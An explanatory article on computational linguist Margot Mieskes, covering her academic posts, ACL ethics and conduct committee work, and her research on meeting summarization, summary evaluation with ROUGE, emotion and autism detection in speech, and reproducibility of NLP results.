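# Margot Mieskes: career and research in natural language processing

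## Who is Margot Mieskes, and what posts has she held?

Margot Mieskes is a German computational linguist. Since 2015 she has been professor of information science at Hochschule Darmstadt (h_da, Darmstadt University of Applied Sciences), which is separate from the Technical University of Darmstadt. She works in natural language processing (NLP), the development and study of computer methods for handling written and spoken language. Her early research was on automatic summarization of texts and conversations. She has since also published on emotion in speech, whether researchers can reproduce one another's results, and bias in language models.

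Most research of this kind starts from a corpus, a collection of texts or transcripts assembled for study. People annotate it with labels such as word classes or quality ratings, which researchers can use to train a program or check its output. The field's main international scholarly society is the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), whose annual conference is also called ACL. In 2026 Mieskes sits on two of the society's committees, one for professional conduct and one for research ethics.

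### Education and posts

Mieskes studied computational linguistics and computer science in Stuttgart and Edinburgh. For her diploma, then the usual German degree at about master's level, she did a project in Cambridge on auditory modelling, the attempt to simulate hearing on a computer. These details come from *Margot Mieskes*, a short biography on Underline, a platform that hosts recordings of many NLP conferences.

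She then moved to Heidelberg for a doctorate at EML Research, now the Heidelberg Institute for Theoretical Studies. Michael Strube supervised her there, and the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg was the partner university. Her thesis was titled *Exploring methods for the automatic summarization of meetings*, according to the Deutsche Digitale Bibliothek's catalogue entry *Margot Mieskes*.

From 2008 to 2013 Mieskes worked for companies, including the European Media Laboratory GmbH. It was also in Heidelberg and is easy to confuse with the research institute because both went by the initials EML. According to Underline, she developed a web-based editor there for writing audio descriptions of films, the spoken commentary that tells blind and partially sighted viewers what is happening on screen.

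She returned to academic research in 2013 with a postdoctoral post at DIPF, an institute for educational research in Frankfurt, where she worked on language technology that could support educational researchers. The post was shared with the Ubiquitous Knowledge Processing (UKP) Lab, Iryna Gurevych's group at the Technical University of Darmstadt. *UKP Wall*, the lab's list of former members who now teach at universities, dates the start of her professorship at Hochschule Darmstadt to April 2015 and gives its subject as the management of research and economic data. Hochschule Darmstadt calls her both professor of information science and professor of research and economic data. Her staff profile there, *Prof. Dr. Margot Mieskes*, also lists her as international representative and as a member of the steering committee of dkmi, one of the university's research centres.

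### Funded projects

The same profile lists projects going back to 2004. The table below uses "participant" where the university doesn't name a specific role for her.

| Project | Years | Funder or lead | Her role |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIANA-Summ (dialogue, anaphors, summarization) | 2004–2007 | German Research Foundation (DFG) | Participant |
| High Quality Voice User Interaction | 2008–2012 | Klaus Tschira Foundation | Participant |
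| AIPHES (preparing information from heterogeneous sources) | 2015–2019 | DFG | Co-applicant and associated professor |
| PARANOIA (NLP for psychotherapy) | 2017–2018 | Hessian Ministry of Science and the Arts | Co-applicant and coordinator |
| VALERIE (evaluation of learning therapy) | 2018–2019 | h_da's own research fund | Participant |
| BigScience (large multilingual language models) | 2021–2022 | Led by the company Hugging Face | Chair of the Social Impact Meta Group |
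| ReproHum (reproducibility of human evaluation) | 2022–2023 | UK research council EPSRC; led by the University of Aberdeen | Participant |

AIPHES was a research training group, a programme in which several professors supervise doctoral students on a common theme. "Associated professor" describes Mieskes's tie to the group, not the academic rank of associate professor. Through the project, she worked with UKP Lab researchers on corpora for summarizing many documents at once, the subject of much of her published work from 2016 to 2020.

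PARANOIA and VALERIE applied language technology to therapy. Her profile also lists applications in other fields, including education research, financial market analysis and support for teachers. Such work depends on data that was not collected for NLP. One of her papers from the PARANOIA years, written with Andreas Stiegelmayr, is about preparing psychotherapy material so that language software can process it.

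ReproHum concerns human evaluation, in which people judge the output of a language system. According to Hochschule Darmstadt's *New projects by Prof. Dr Margot Mieskes*, the project aimed to develop a method for testing whether repeating an evaluation produces the same judgements, and a way for many laboratories to run those tests together. For Hochschule Darmstadt's part of the project, Mieskes and Jacob Georg Benz repeated a listening test on computer-generated speech.

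Her invited talks cover a similar range, including both summarization and the reliability of research methods. In June 2017 she gave a keynote, "Computer, Summarize Service Records", at the Swiss conference SwissText, and that September she lectured on the reliability of methods in NLP at a summer school in Duisburg. In 2022 she spoke about ethics at the Austrian Institute of Technology and, at a workshop on negative results, joined a panel on how much annotator disagreement matters.

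### Offices in the ACL

Mieskes's longest-running office in the society is her seat on the Professional Conduct Committee, which handles complaints under the ACL's anti-harassment policy. ACL members can take a complaint to anyone on the committee, all of whom have had training in mediation. Complaints are confidential, but according to ACL's *Professional Conduct Committee*, the committee cannot act on one without telling the person it concerns, which in many cases also reveals who complained. It therefore warns complainants before it shares anything and names them only with their explicit consent. The ACL lists Mieskes as a member from 2020 to 2027, with English and German as her languages.

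The Ethics Committee deals with research rather than conduct between people. When the ACL formed it in 2021, it asked the committee to draw up guidelines for handling ethical concerns, keep practice consistent across the society's conferences, tell members how to report a concern, and publish teaching material on the limits and social effects of language technology. Its three co-chairs and six other members represent three world regions. Mieskes joined in January 2025 as a member for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and her term runs to 2027. She has not been a co-chair. The committee currently lists Aurélie Névéol, Zhijing Jin and Min-Yen Kan in that role.

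The ACL Ethics Committee meets once a month, shifting the time by eight hours at each meeting so that no time zone always has the inconvenient slot. In the committee's *2026Q1 Reports* (2026), the co-chairs write that it recently added teaching material and an updated reading list to its website, helped choose the winner of a social impact award at the European conference, and advised on the licence for a corpus of peer reviews. The report does not break this work down by person, so how much of it Mieskes did is unknown.

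Before she joined the committee, Mieskes did ethics reviews of individual papers. She sat on the ethics review board of EMNLP 2020, a large conference on empirical methods in NLP, and reviewed for NAACL, the ACL's North American conference, in 2021 and 2022. In *Ethical Reviewing Recommendations*, Li and Ducel tell ethics reviewers to judge only whether the research carries a greater risk of harm than the field's norms allow, and not to assess equations, experimental design or writing style. Reviewers must relate each problem to the ACL's code of ethics and suggest how the authors could address it. They may not apply national rules. For example, they may not fault authors for paying annotators less than the British minimum wage, but may ask whether the annotators received at least a living minimum wage for the place where they live. Only about 4% of submissions have gone through a full ethics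 review.

Reviewers can come under pressure from an employer or a government. NAACL 2021's *Ethics Committee* explains that the conference therefore assigned no reviewer a paper from the country where they worked, so Mieskes could not be given papers from Germany.

She was also a tutorial chair of ACL 2023 in Toronto, with Yun-Nung Chen and Siva Reddy. The chairs help select the tutorials, which are short courses that researchers teach at the conference. The three also edited the volume of tutorial abstracts.

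### The responsible research checklist

Mieskes worked on the Responsible NLP Research checklist, which a large share of NLP authors now have to fill in. The programme chairs of NAACL 2022, Marine Carpuat, Marie-Catherine de Marneffe and Ivan Vladimir Meza Ruiz, developed it with Jesse Dodge of the Allen Institute for AI. Earlier chairs had told them that reviewers flagged ethical problems inconsistently and too late. In NAACL 2022's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research*, the three chairs name Mieskes among the people who worked on the checklist with them, and write that ethics should not be an afterthought handled separately from the technical review.

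Mieskes and Anna Rogers contributed to the checklist but were not reproducibility chairs for NAACL 2022, though the checklist's credit line is ambiguous. In it, ACL Rolling Review, the society's central system for peer review, thanks "the other NAACL 2022 reproducibility chairs" for their input and then, after only a comma, lists Mieskes, Rogers and the society's Ethics Committee. The conference proceedings (ACL, 2022) name five reproducibility chairs: Niranjan Balasubramanian, Jesse Dodge, Annie Louis, Daniel Deutsch and Yash Kumar Lal. They list Mieskes as one of eleven ethics reviewers and, separately, as a contributor to the checklist. ACL Rolling Review's *Arr Changes December* (2021) puts Rogers's name before hers, directly after the chairs, which also makes sense only if the two women were contributors in their own right.

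That announcement also made the new checklist compulsory for every author from December 2021. Until then, ACL Rolling Review had only encouraged authors to use two checklists, one on ethics and one on reproducibility. Authors must now say whether the paper discusses its limitations and risks, whether they had a licence for their data, how much computing they used and with what settings, and whether a reported score is an average or comes from a single run. Those who employed annotators have to report the instructions, the pay and how they obtained consent. Authors can answer "no" if they give a reason, but ACL Rolling Review rejects without review any submission that systematically offers neither the information nor a justification. One question covers the exact version of any scoring software, because two implementations of the same measure can give slightly different results. Mieskes's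 own reproduction studies depend on such details, though the credits don't show which questions, if any, she suggested.

### Peer review, teaching and editing

Mieskes has worked on ordinary peer review as much as on ethics review. The ACL named her an outstanding reviewer at its 2020 conference, where she, Kevin Cohen, Karën Fort and Névéol also taught a tutorial on how to review. The tutorial's abstract, *Reviewing Natural Language Processing Research* (Cohen, Fort and colleagues, 2020), states that the field had too few reviewers for the number of papers. Its conferences had rejected work that proved very important after other conferences accepted it. They also seemed to favour papers that reported high performance "with perhaps not much else of interest in them". The four teachers held that reviewing is a skill people can learn, and they gave much of the session to practice.

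They offered the tutorial again in 2021 at the ACL's European conference, now with Anna Rogers. They added that the field assumes young researchers learn to review during their doctorate, but some never do, and people who come to NLP from other fields may have had no chance to practise. Neither abstract gives figures for these claims, so the list is best read as the judgement of experienced reviewers. The complaint about high scores is closest to Mieskes's research, since a high score means little if nobody else can reproduce it.

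A few years later she co-wrote *What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?* (2024) with a large group that included Gurevych, Névéol and Rogers. The paper follows a manuscript through peer review at an AI conference, from submission to the final version, and considers where language technology could help at each stage and where it should not be used.

Mieskes has also worked on how universities teach NLP. She co-edited the proceedings of the ACL community's Teaching NLP workshop in 2021, 2024 and 2026, with a largely different team each time. In 2023 she co-edited the proceedings of a first German counterpart, which the organisers planned for KONVENS, the German NLP conference. She also taught outside h_da, at TU Darmstadt, where she and Eneldo Loza Mencía were the contacts for *Automatic Text Summarization*, a course in which students worked on a solution in small groups and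 presented it. Loza Mencía was later her co-author on a data set about the quality of summaries.

In July 2025 she was one of ten presenters, most of them from the Ethics Committee, of an ethics tutorial at the ACL conference. *Navigating Ethical Challenges in NLP* (Benotti, Ducel and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for the tutorial, which was based on case studies and group work. Participants practised deciding when a paper needs an ethics review and writing the section in which authors discuss the ethics of their work. They also helped extend the course material for public use, and the committee has since put material from the tutorial on its website.

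She is currently guest-editing a special issue on ethics for *Computational Linguistics*, the field's oldest journal, with Fort and with Zeerak Talat of the University of Edinburgh. ACL Announcements (2026) sent out the call for papers, *Special issue on ethics in NLP and CL in Computational Linguistics Journal*, in June. Beyond work on measuring bias, the editors invite critiques of bias research itself, analyses of power and conflicts of interest, and papers on the environmental impact of language technology and on the people who label its data. They also ask for "Luddite and decomputing perspectives", meaning arguments for using less of the technology. Submissions are due by 27 November 2026, and the editors plan to notify authors in February 2027 and expect the issue to appear in October 2027.

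Mieskes has worked most often with Fort and Névéol in these activities. With them she surveyed the NLP community in 2019 about reproducing research results, taught the reviewing tutorials, and built a multilingual corpus of stereotypes, published in 2024. She worked on summarization with Gurevych and Christian M. Meyer, then with Christopher Tauchmann, and on summarizing conversations with Don Tuggener and Mark Cieliebak. She also worked with Ulrike Padó on the automatic grading of short exam answers, and with Nadine Probol on emotion and on signs of autism in speech.

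## What has she found about summarizing and analysing speech and text?

In automatic summarization, a computer produces a short version of a text or conversation. An extractive program selects passages from the source, while an abstractive one writes new sentences. Mieskes began with meetings, which are harder to summarize than news articles. An article has complete sentences, paragraphs and usually a single narrator, whereas people in a meeting interrupt one another, abandon sentences and change the subject without saying so.

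Meetings are also long, and little of what people say in them belongs in a summary. In QMSum, a widely used collection of 232 meetings, the average meeting has about 9,000 words and 557 speaking turns, while the average summary has 70 words. Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues (2024) add in *What's under the hood* that participants often rely on earlier discussions they never mention, and that a summary has to credit each statement to the right person.

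### From transcript to summary

At EML Research, Mieskes and her supervisor Michael Strube built programs for several of the steps between a raw transcript and a summary. An invented conversation illustrates these steps. Someone in a meeting says, "So the, uh, the budget is, we need the budget by Friday." A colleague replies, "Okay, I'll send the budget Friday." The first speaker adds, "And one microphone keeps cutting out. The microphones are old, maybe it's the batteries."

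A program called a tagger first labels each word with its part of speech. "Budget" is a noun, "need" a verb and "uh" an interjection. The taggers available in 2006 were trained on written text, where "uh" is rare and most sentences have an end. In *Part-of-Speech Tagging of Transcribed Speech*, Mieskes and Strube (2006) ran four of them on meeting transcripts and corrected the output by hand. They used the corrections to measure the taggers' errors and then retrain them. With little time, money or help with the annotation, they achieved results comparable to those reported for the same taggers on written text.

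The transcripts came from the ICSI corpus, a set of recorded real research group meetings at an institute in Berkeley. According to HITS's *POS Annotation for ICSI Meeting Recorder Data*, the hand-corrected part covers 12 meetings. The retrained taggers then labelled the whole corpus, and other researchers can download both sets of labels.

Disfluencies come next. These are the hesitations, repetitions and false starts that make up roughly 5% to 15% of spontaneous speech. In the example they are "the, uh," and the abandoned "the budget is". In *A Three-stage Disfluency Classifier for Multi Party Dialogues*, Mieskes and Strube (2008) combined one module of regular expressions (hand-written patterns that match particular strings of characters) with two modules that learn from data. A fixed pattern can catch "uh", but a program needs more context to recognise that the speaker gave up on "the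 budget is". Deleting both disfluencies leaves "So we need the budget by Friday." Mieskes and Strube report that their system outperformed earlier ones for conversations among several people.

A transcript has no paragraphs, so a program also has to detect where the subject changes. In *Parameters for Topic Boundary Detection in Multi-Party Dialogues*, Mieskes and Strube (2008) linked stretches of talk that contain the same words. For example, if two remarks share the words "budget" and "Friday", and a third remark about microphones shares only "the" with them, the boundary falls before the third.

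The two tested the method on several versions of the words, and it worked better on some than on others. Stemming cuts off endings so that "microphone" and "microphones" match. Stopword filtering drops words that turn up everywhere, such as "the". They tried one stopword list made from text and one made from speech, where a word like "okay" is just as uninformative. On standard measures, their method beat the leading one they compared it with. It still misses the link when a speaker switches from "budget" to "money" without changing the subject.

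Working out that the batteries are the microphone's, though nobody has said so, is a different problem. Linguists call this bridging, and a program needs knowledge of the world to do it. In *Knowledge Sources for Bridging Resolution in Multi-Party Dialog*, Müller, Mieskes and Strube (2008) had annotators mark such cases in conversations, then checked by hand whether Wikipedia and WordNet, a database of English words and the relations between them, contained the missing knowledge. Wikipedia generally covered more of it.

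With the transcript in this state, an extractive summarizer might pick out "we need the budget by Friday". But a summarizer trained on one kind of conversation normally needs expensive new annotation to handle a slightly different kind. In *Improving extractive dialogue summarization by utilizing human feedback*, Mieskes, Müller and Strube (2007) proposed letting users correct the summarizer's imperfect summaries on screen. The system would add each corrected summary to its training data, and they expected it to adapt to the new material as people used the system.

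Meeting summarization is also the subject of Mieskes's doctoral thesis. The Deutsche Digitale Bibliothek records its title in German and English, and the German title describes it as an *Untersuchung* (investigation) of methods. This fits the papers, which break the problem into steps.

She came back to tagging in 2019, this time for scanned documents. Optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns a scanned page into text, misreads some letters. In experiments on English and German, Mieskes and Schmunk (2019) found in *OCR Quality and NLP Preprocessing* that even a small drop in OCR quality considerably raised the error rate of later steps such as tagging.

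### Coherent extracts

In the AIPHES group, Mieskes turned to summarizing many documents at once. Researchers usually score a program's summary against a reference summary written by a person. People paraphrase and condense, so their summaries read well, but the wording no longer follows the sources, which makes it hard to evaluate a program against them. Most programs of the time copied sentences and left them in no particular order, so their output was easier to check but lacked coherence.

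In *Bridging the gap between extractive and abstractive summaries* (2016), Benikova, Mieskes and colleagues proposed the coherent extract, a reference summary that falls between the two types. Annotators take its content from the sources, edit it as little as possible and put it in a sensible order. Because they record each step, researchers can test separately whether a program finds the important content and whether it removes repetition.

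The sources came from the Deutscher Bildungsserver, a German web portal for education. Its editors try to introduce each topic with a short overview, but they have hundreds of topics and keep updating them. The group chose ten topics, including healthy eating, school mediation and right-wing extremism, each with 4 to 14 documents. The documents ranged from news articles to syllabuses and interest groups' descriptions of themselves. Most earlier corpora had used a single kind of text, usually news.

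Four graduate students did the annotation, at least two per topic. They first marked "nuggets", important pieces of text that contained at least a noun and a verb and were no longer than a sentence. They then grouped nuggets with the same meaning and kept the best one from each group. Finally, they turned these into full sentences, ordered them and added connecting words such as "however". They also replaced words that made no sense out of context. If a nugget read "they often lack a teaching qualification", the annotator would have to write who "they" were.

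The resulting 33 summaries of 92 documents averaged 566 tokens (words and punctuation marks), about 12% of the length of the sources. The group set no length limit, and the summaries ranged from 173 to 2,494 tokens. Even trained annotators with a detailed guidebook evidently differed over how much to keep, which makes it harder to treat any one summary as the right answer.

Benikova and colleagues compared the coherent extracts with unordered collections of sentences and with automatic summaries, using automatic scores and human ratings on a five-point scale. They concluded that automatic scores alone were not enough to judge a summary's quality, and that evaluation should take coherence into account. A later release, the *DBS Corpus*, has 93 summaries of 293 documents on 30 topics.

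The same four researchers built the annotation tool for this work, MDSWriter, which takes annotators through the steps in order. Mieskes had already helped the UKP Lab develop DKPro Agreement, a general software library from 2014 that calculates how far annotators agree. In 2015, Sebastian Henß, Mieskes and Iryna Gurevych wrote a paper on a summarizer that uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a reward. In 2018, Mieskes and colleagues built another corpus in which each summary is a tree, with general statements near the root and specific facts and opinions on the branches.

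### What a ROUGE score measures

The automatic scores in most of this research come from ROUGE, a family of measures that count the words or word sequences a summary shares with a reference. The simplest version is ROUGE-1 recall:

ROUGE-1 recall = matched reference words ÷ all reference words

Suppose the reference is "the board approved the new budget" and a program writes "the board rejected the new budget". The program's summary reverses the meaning, but five of the six reference words match, so its ROUGE-1 score is 5/6, or 0.83. ROUGE-2 is stricter because it counts pairs of neighbouring words. Three of the five pairs match, for a score of 0.6. "Directors passed next year's spending plan" could be an accurate paraphrase, yet it scores zero on both measures.

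Longer summaries also tend to get higher recall, since extra words can add matches but never remove any. Researchers often report recall together with precision, the share of the summary's own words that match, but precision is also 0.83 here, so it doesn't reflect the reversed meaning either.

In *A Data Set for the Analysis of Text Quality Dimensions*, Mieskes, Loza Mencía and Kronsbein (2020) asked which aspects of quality measures like ROUGE capture. In two experiments, they assessed automatic summaries of multiple documents on separate dimensions, including grammaticality, readability and coherence. They compared the results with ROUGE and two other measures, PEAK and JSD. PEAK measures shared content, and JSD compares how often words occur in two texts.

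Variants of ROUGE did correlate with several of the quality dimensions. Counting matching words can therefore indicate quality across a large set of summaries, though the budget example shows that it is not a reliable guide to any single one. Some summarizers also did better than others on particular dimensions, a difference that a single overall score can hide. The three made the data public so that others could develop more specialised measures.

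The Pyramid method compares meaning instead of words. Annotators break the reference summaries into content units no longer than a clause, and a unit counts for more if several references contain it. "The board approved the budget" would be one unit, and a summary that said the board rejected the budget would get no credit for it. The drawback is the manual work, which later researchers tried to automate.

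Both methods were developed mainly for English. ROUGE matches word forms, so it can work less well for languages with many endings or long compounds. In German, for example, it counts *Haushalt* (budget) and *Haushaltsplan* (budget plan) as different words. In *Language Agnostic Automatic Summarization Evaluation*, Tauchmann and Mieskes (2020) tested ROUGE and an automatic version of Pyramid on several English and non-English data sets and found that both could be adapted to other languages.

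Researchers often compare a new summarizer with scores copied from earlier papers. Mieskes examined the risks of this practice in 2022 by trying to repeat published results. Teachers make a similar comparison when they mark a short exam answer against a model answer. She and Ulrike Padó published on reducing the effort of such grading in 2018 and on its connection with summarization evaluation in 2019.

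### Which summary suits which conversation?

Even a perfect measure would not settle what a summary of a conversation should contain. Tuggener, Mieskes and colleagues knew of no well-founded theory of this, so in *Are We Summarizing the Right Way?* (2021) they adopted one from linguistics, Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe's model of six dialogue types. They derived the ideal contents of a summary from the purpose of each type.

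| Dialogue type | Main goal | What a summary should contain first |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Resolve a conflict of views by talking | The points of view and any resolution |
| Negotiation | Make a deal | The final deal |
| Inquiry | Increase knowledge and reach agreement | The initial question and the new knowledge |
| Deliberation | Reach a decision | The decision |
| Information-seeking | Spread knowledge | The initial problem and the solution |
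| Eristics (quarrelling) | Reach at least a provisional accommodation | The initial conflict and any agreement |

The four researchers did this mapping separately and then compared notes. They report that their versions largely overlapped and never conflicted.

They then reviewed the existing data sets of spoken dialogue and found that few labelled these contents explicitly. Most offered summaries organised by topic, and annotators had often been told little more than to keep whatever was highly relevant. Meetings were the exception, because several groups had marked decisions and action items, but nobody had labelled the arguments or the speakers' stances in a structured way.

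Some of the reference summaries were also originally written for another purpose. Those for broadcast interviews and podcasts were descriptions by the programmes' makers, who may have wanted to attract an audience more than to inform it. A summarization system trained on them could learn to write advertisements. AMI, another widely used meeting corpus, consists of design meetings in which four people play assigned roles, whereas the ICSI meetings were real.

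The table by Tuggener and colleagues has clear limits, and they did not present it as a rulebook. Real conversations mix several types, and the model produced no clear result for informal telephone calls. The table also starts from the purpose of the conversation, which may differ from what a reader wants. For example, someone who missed a meeting may only need to know which tasks they were assigned.

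### How researchers produce and judge summaries now

Large language models have since changed how people make summaries. These programs are trained on large amounts of text to estimate how probable words are in their context. Current ones can write an abstractive summary directly from a transcript, so most systems no longer need a separate tagger, disfluency detector or topic finder. In *Tell me what I need to know*, Kirstein, Ruas and colleagues (2024) explored summaries that are tailored to a particular reader and draw on both the transcript and other material, such as presentation slides. In 2025 Kirstein and colleagues called for rethinking summarization to give users more control and make summaries more personalized and faithful to the source.

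Companies also split summarization into several steps, each run by a model, and call the result an agentic system. *Lessons from the field*, a case study of one such system for conversations among several people, reports that users' requirements for a good summary keep changing, a difficulty that fixed research data sets rarely capture.

*CADS* (2024), a review of research on abstractive dialogue summarization, reports that programs had become much better at handling spoken language but still struggled to understand a conversation, get the facts right and choose what matters. Evaluation has moved more slowly, and ROUGE was still among the established measures.

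Kirstein, Wahle and colleagues tested how well such measures detect errors. Four graduate students looked for mistakes in five models' summaries of 35 meetings, 175 summaries in all. The automatic scores matched the students' judgements only weakly or moderately. For about a third of the pairings between a measure and a type of error, there were signs that the error left the score unchanged or even raised it. Invented content often raised the score. ROUGE scores did fall when information was missing, but not in proportion to the harm done to the summary. The models, which included GPT-3.5, are now old, so the number of mistakes they made is a poor guide to current systems, but the faults in the measures remain. Researchers now also use language models to grade summaries, and check those grades against human judgement.

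### Emotion and autism in speech

Mieskes's later work on speech covers how people talk as well as what they say. In *Emotions in Spoken Language*, Probol and Mieskes (2023) tested how much the tone of voice missing from a transcript matters for recognising emotion. They used IEMOCAP, a data set of recordings and transcripts that people had labelled by emotion, and built three models, using text alone, sound alone and both.

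Text alone worked better than sound alone, and combining them worked best, so sound carries information that the words do not. The result may not apply directly to everyday speech, because the speakers in IEMOCAP are actors who worked partly from scripts. When Probol and Mieskes examined the mistakes, they traced many to problems in the data, such as poor recordings, and found others that would not surprise a human listener.

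Probol and Mieskes then surveyed research on detecting autism from speech, drawing on medicine and psychology as well as NLP. *Autism Detection in Speech* (2024) covers cues such as intonation, speaking rate, disfluencies and how easily a person produces words. It also considers other conditions that often accompany autism and can cause detection errors.

They found no study that combined audio and transcript features, the approach that had worked best in their own emotion experiment. Most NLP studies also relied on older machine learning methods instead of transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. The more serious gap was that female patients were severely under-researched, so even a detector with good published results might miss autism in women and girls.

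## Can published results in her field be repeated?

Published NLP results often cannot be repeated, usually because something needed to repeat them is missing. To run an experiment again, a researcher needs the original data, code and settings. If people judged the output, the researcher also needs the items and instructions they saw and a description of who they were. Mieskes's work on this problem began with data in 2017 and had extended to human judges by 2023.

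In 2021, Belz, Shimorina and colleagues wrote in *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing* that the field was far from agreeing on how to define or measure reproducibility, and that views were drifting further apart. In *R3*, a talk at the SwissText conference, Mieskes (2025) used definitions that Kevin Cohen and others had proposed in 2018. Under these definitions, an experiment is replicable if someone can run it again, and its outcome is reproducible if the second run leads to the same result.

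A reproduction repeats a published experiment to see whether the same result comes out, though several of Mieskes's papers call this replication. "The same result" can mean three things. A value is a number, such as a score of 0.38. A finding is a relationship between values, for example that one system scores higher than another. A conclusion is the broad claim the authors draw from their findings. A second run can produce different values every time and still support the conclusion.

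### Missing data and unreported anonymization

For *A Quantitative Study of Data in the NLP community* (2017), Mieskes checked 1,758 papers from five 2016 conferences by hand. In 704 of them (40%), researchers had collected new data or changed an existing data set. The share was 56% at LREC, a conference on language resources, and between 26% and 31% at the other four.

Her figures on whether others could obtain the data are slightly inconsistent. She counts 468 papers with a download link, which is 66% of 704, but reports 58% in the text and 65.2% in the table. She puts papers without a link at 35% in the text and 31.4% in the table. She reports that 18% of all links were dead in the text, but gives 15.7% in the table and does not say what that figure is a share of. Some papers used more than one data set, which may explain part of the mismatch. Whichever figures are right, about a third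 of the papers gave no link, and at least 15% of the links had stopped working within about a year. Most of the dead links led to personal pages at research institutions. Only about 21% of the data was on public services such as GitHub, where access does not depend on one person staying in a job.

Mieskes also checked how many papers reported anonymizing sensitive data. She defined this as whatever users write about themselves online, as well as data from devices such as phones that could identify a person. About 32.8% of the 704 papers (roughly 231) used social media or other sensitive data, and about 3.5% of those (about 8) reported anonymizing it. Some of the others had clearly not anonymized their data, since they discussed users by name or alias.

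LREC papers also included medical data and recordings of children, elderly people and people with voice disorders. Mieskes found signs of anonymization in 10% of these cases. A slide in her 2025 talk gives 10% without limiting it to these cases, so the higher number is not evidence that practice has improved since 2017.

The study is good evidence of what authors reported in 2016 but much weaker evidence of what they did. Authors who don't mention anonymization may still have anonymized their data, and Mieskes writes that most of them possibly did. She did not open the data sets or write to the authors, which would have meant contacting more than 700 people. She also covered only one year and classified the papers alone, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have disagreed.

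Protecting privacy can also make results harder to reproduce. Researchers are often not allowed to share the social media posts they collect, so nobody else can check their results on the same data. As a long-term solution, Mieskes suggested virtual research environments, where outsiders could work with sensitive data without receiving a copy.

Her more immediate proposal was a checklist for authors and reviewers, several years before ACL Rolling Review made its own compulsory. It asks:

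- whether the authors collected data
- how they collected and processed it
- which existing data they used or extended
- whether the paper gives a link or a contact
- whether that link leads to a private page, a research institute or an official repository

She wanted conferences to allow an extra page for these details and journals to require data to be available. She also called for shared repositories that do not depend on any one laboratory. Two already existed, but researchers had largely stopped adding to them. The ACL's repository listed nine resources, the newest from 2011. The LRE Map, a catalogue of language resources, had more than 2,000 corpora but nothing newer than 2014, so it included none of the data in her sample.

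### What researchers say about their own attempts

In October 2018, Mieskes, Karën Fort and colleagues invited researchers to fill in a five-minute questionnaire in a notice titled *CFP in a Survey on Reproducibility in NLP*. Mieskes, Fort, Aurélie Névéol, Cyril Grouin and Kevin Cohen published the results as *NLP Community Perspectives on Replicability* (2019).

They received 225 responses, most often from graduate students and postdocs. The 18 questions covered how important people thought reproduction was, whether they had tried it, how it turned out, where they found the material and whether the original authors helped. About 70% had tried to reproduce their own work and about 60% someone else's. Many questions allowed several answers, so the percentages below are shares of answers, not of people.

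| Outcome | Own work | Someone else's work |
|---|---|---|
| Same conclusions or same figures | 70% | About 40% |
| System ran, but results differed significantly | Just under 10% | 34% |
| Could not find the material or get the system to work | 15% | 23% |

In her 2025 talk, Mieskes gives success rates of 23.1% for reproducing one's own work and 40% for reproducing other people's. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because the first counts only answers that reported the same figures, while the second also counts those that reported the same conclusions. Counting both, the rate for one's own work is 70%.

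The survey's main conclusion is that access to code and data is not enough. The best support for this is that in 34% of answers, people got someone else's system running but obtained significantly different results. In about 14% of answers, people reported that they could not find the settings, and a similar share reported this for code.

When they got stuck, 40% of the respondents had asked the authors for help. Only about 30% of the answers describe a helpful reply, while 20% mention an unhelpful one and 24% no reply. In 13%, the person had left the laboratory or the email bounced.

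It is hard to say how well the respondents represent the field. Mieskes and her four co-authors advertised the survey on several mailing lists and on LinkedIn, and did not know how many people they reached. They estimated a response rate of about 20% by assuming a population of 1,000, roughly the attendance at an ACL conference. Researchers who care about reproduction were probably more likely to answer, and only two respondents called such work unimportant. The team considers this bias unlikely because some comments were dismissive, including one that described ten-year-old systems as irrelevant, but a few such comments don't rule it out.

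They recommend that authors try to reproduce their own experiment before submitting the final paper, and that reviewers check the supplementary material for gaps. They also want journals and conferences to publish failed reproductions, which would give researchers credit for work that now earns them little.

### One set of summaries, many scores

In *Replicability under Near-Perfect Conditions* (2022), Mieskes then turned to two summarization competitions, DUC 2002 and DUC 2004, for which everything needed to repeat the results seemed to be available. The organisers had published the reference summaries and the competing programs' summaries. ROUGE, the software that scores a summary by the words it shares with a reference, is also public. Anyone should therefore be able to rescore the summaries and get the same numbers as in the literature.

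She rescored several competitors' summaries, changing only the ROUGE settings. The organisers identified the systems by number. S28 summarized single documents in 2002, and S65 was the best system for sets of documents in 2004.

| ROUGE setting | S28 (2002) | S65 (2004) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stemming nor stopword filtering | Not given | 0.359 |
| Stemming | 0.473 | 0.383 |
| Stopword filtering | 0.395 | 0.271 |
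| Both | 0.421 | 0.306 |
| Range of scores in earlier papers | 0.428–0.489 | 0.305–0.391 |

The highest of her four scores for S65 is 42% above the lowest. Stemming raises the score because more words match, and stopword filtering lowers it because the most common shared words no longer count. A third setting is the number of words ROUGE scores, which one earlier paper set to 250 although the summaries were supposed to stop at about 100.

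These settings explain much of the disagreement over S65. The lowest published score is almost the same as her score with both options on, and the official score of 0.382 is within 0.001 of her score with stemming alone. Mieskes still lists S65 among the results she failed to reproduce, which seems strict.

Differences of this size matter because competing systems often have similar scores. Hong and colleagues had published the output of twelve summarizers, whose ROUGE-1 scores range from 0.353 to 0.398. Stemming alone changed S65's score by 0.024, more than half of that range. A researcher who copies a competing system's score from a paper that used different settings could report an improvement that does not exist.

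When Mieskes rescored those twelve systems with the settings Hong and colleagues gave, 22 of the 36 scores differed from the published ones, but by no more than 0.0004. She also ran two summarizers. One came with detailed instructions for retraining and scored 0.400, within the margin of error of the published 0.407. The other was MEAD, a freely available program. Earlier papers reported scores between 0.364 and 0.383 for it, but her best result was 0.349.

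About 40% of the papers she examined reported all their ROUGE settings, and almost half reported none. The study covers two old data sets and one scoring method, so it can't show how large the problem is elsewhere in NLP. But a modern machine learning system has many more settings than ROUGE, so a paper about one can leave out far more.

### When people are the measuring instrument

Researchers who distrust automatic scores turn to human judges, and they also use human judgements to check the automatic scores. In *Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2023) point out that researchers therefore can't know how reliable the automatic scores are without knowing how reliable the human judgements are. The paper has about 40 authors, including Mieskes, and comes from ReproHum, the project on the reproducibility of human evaluation.

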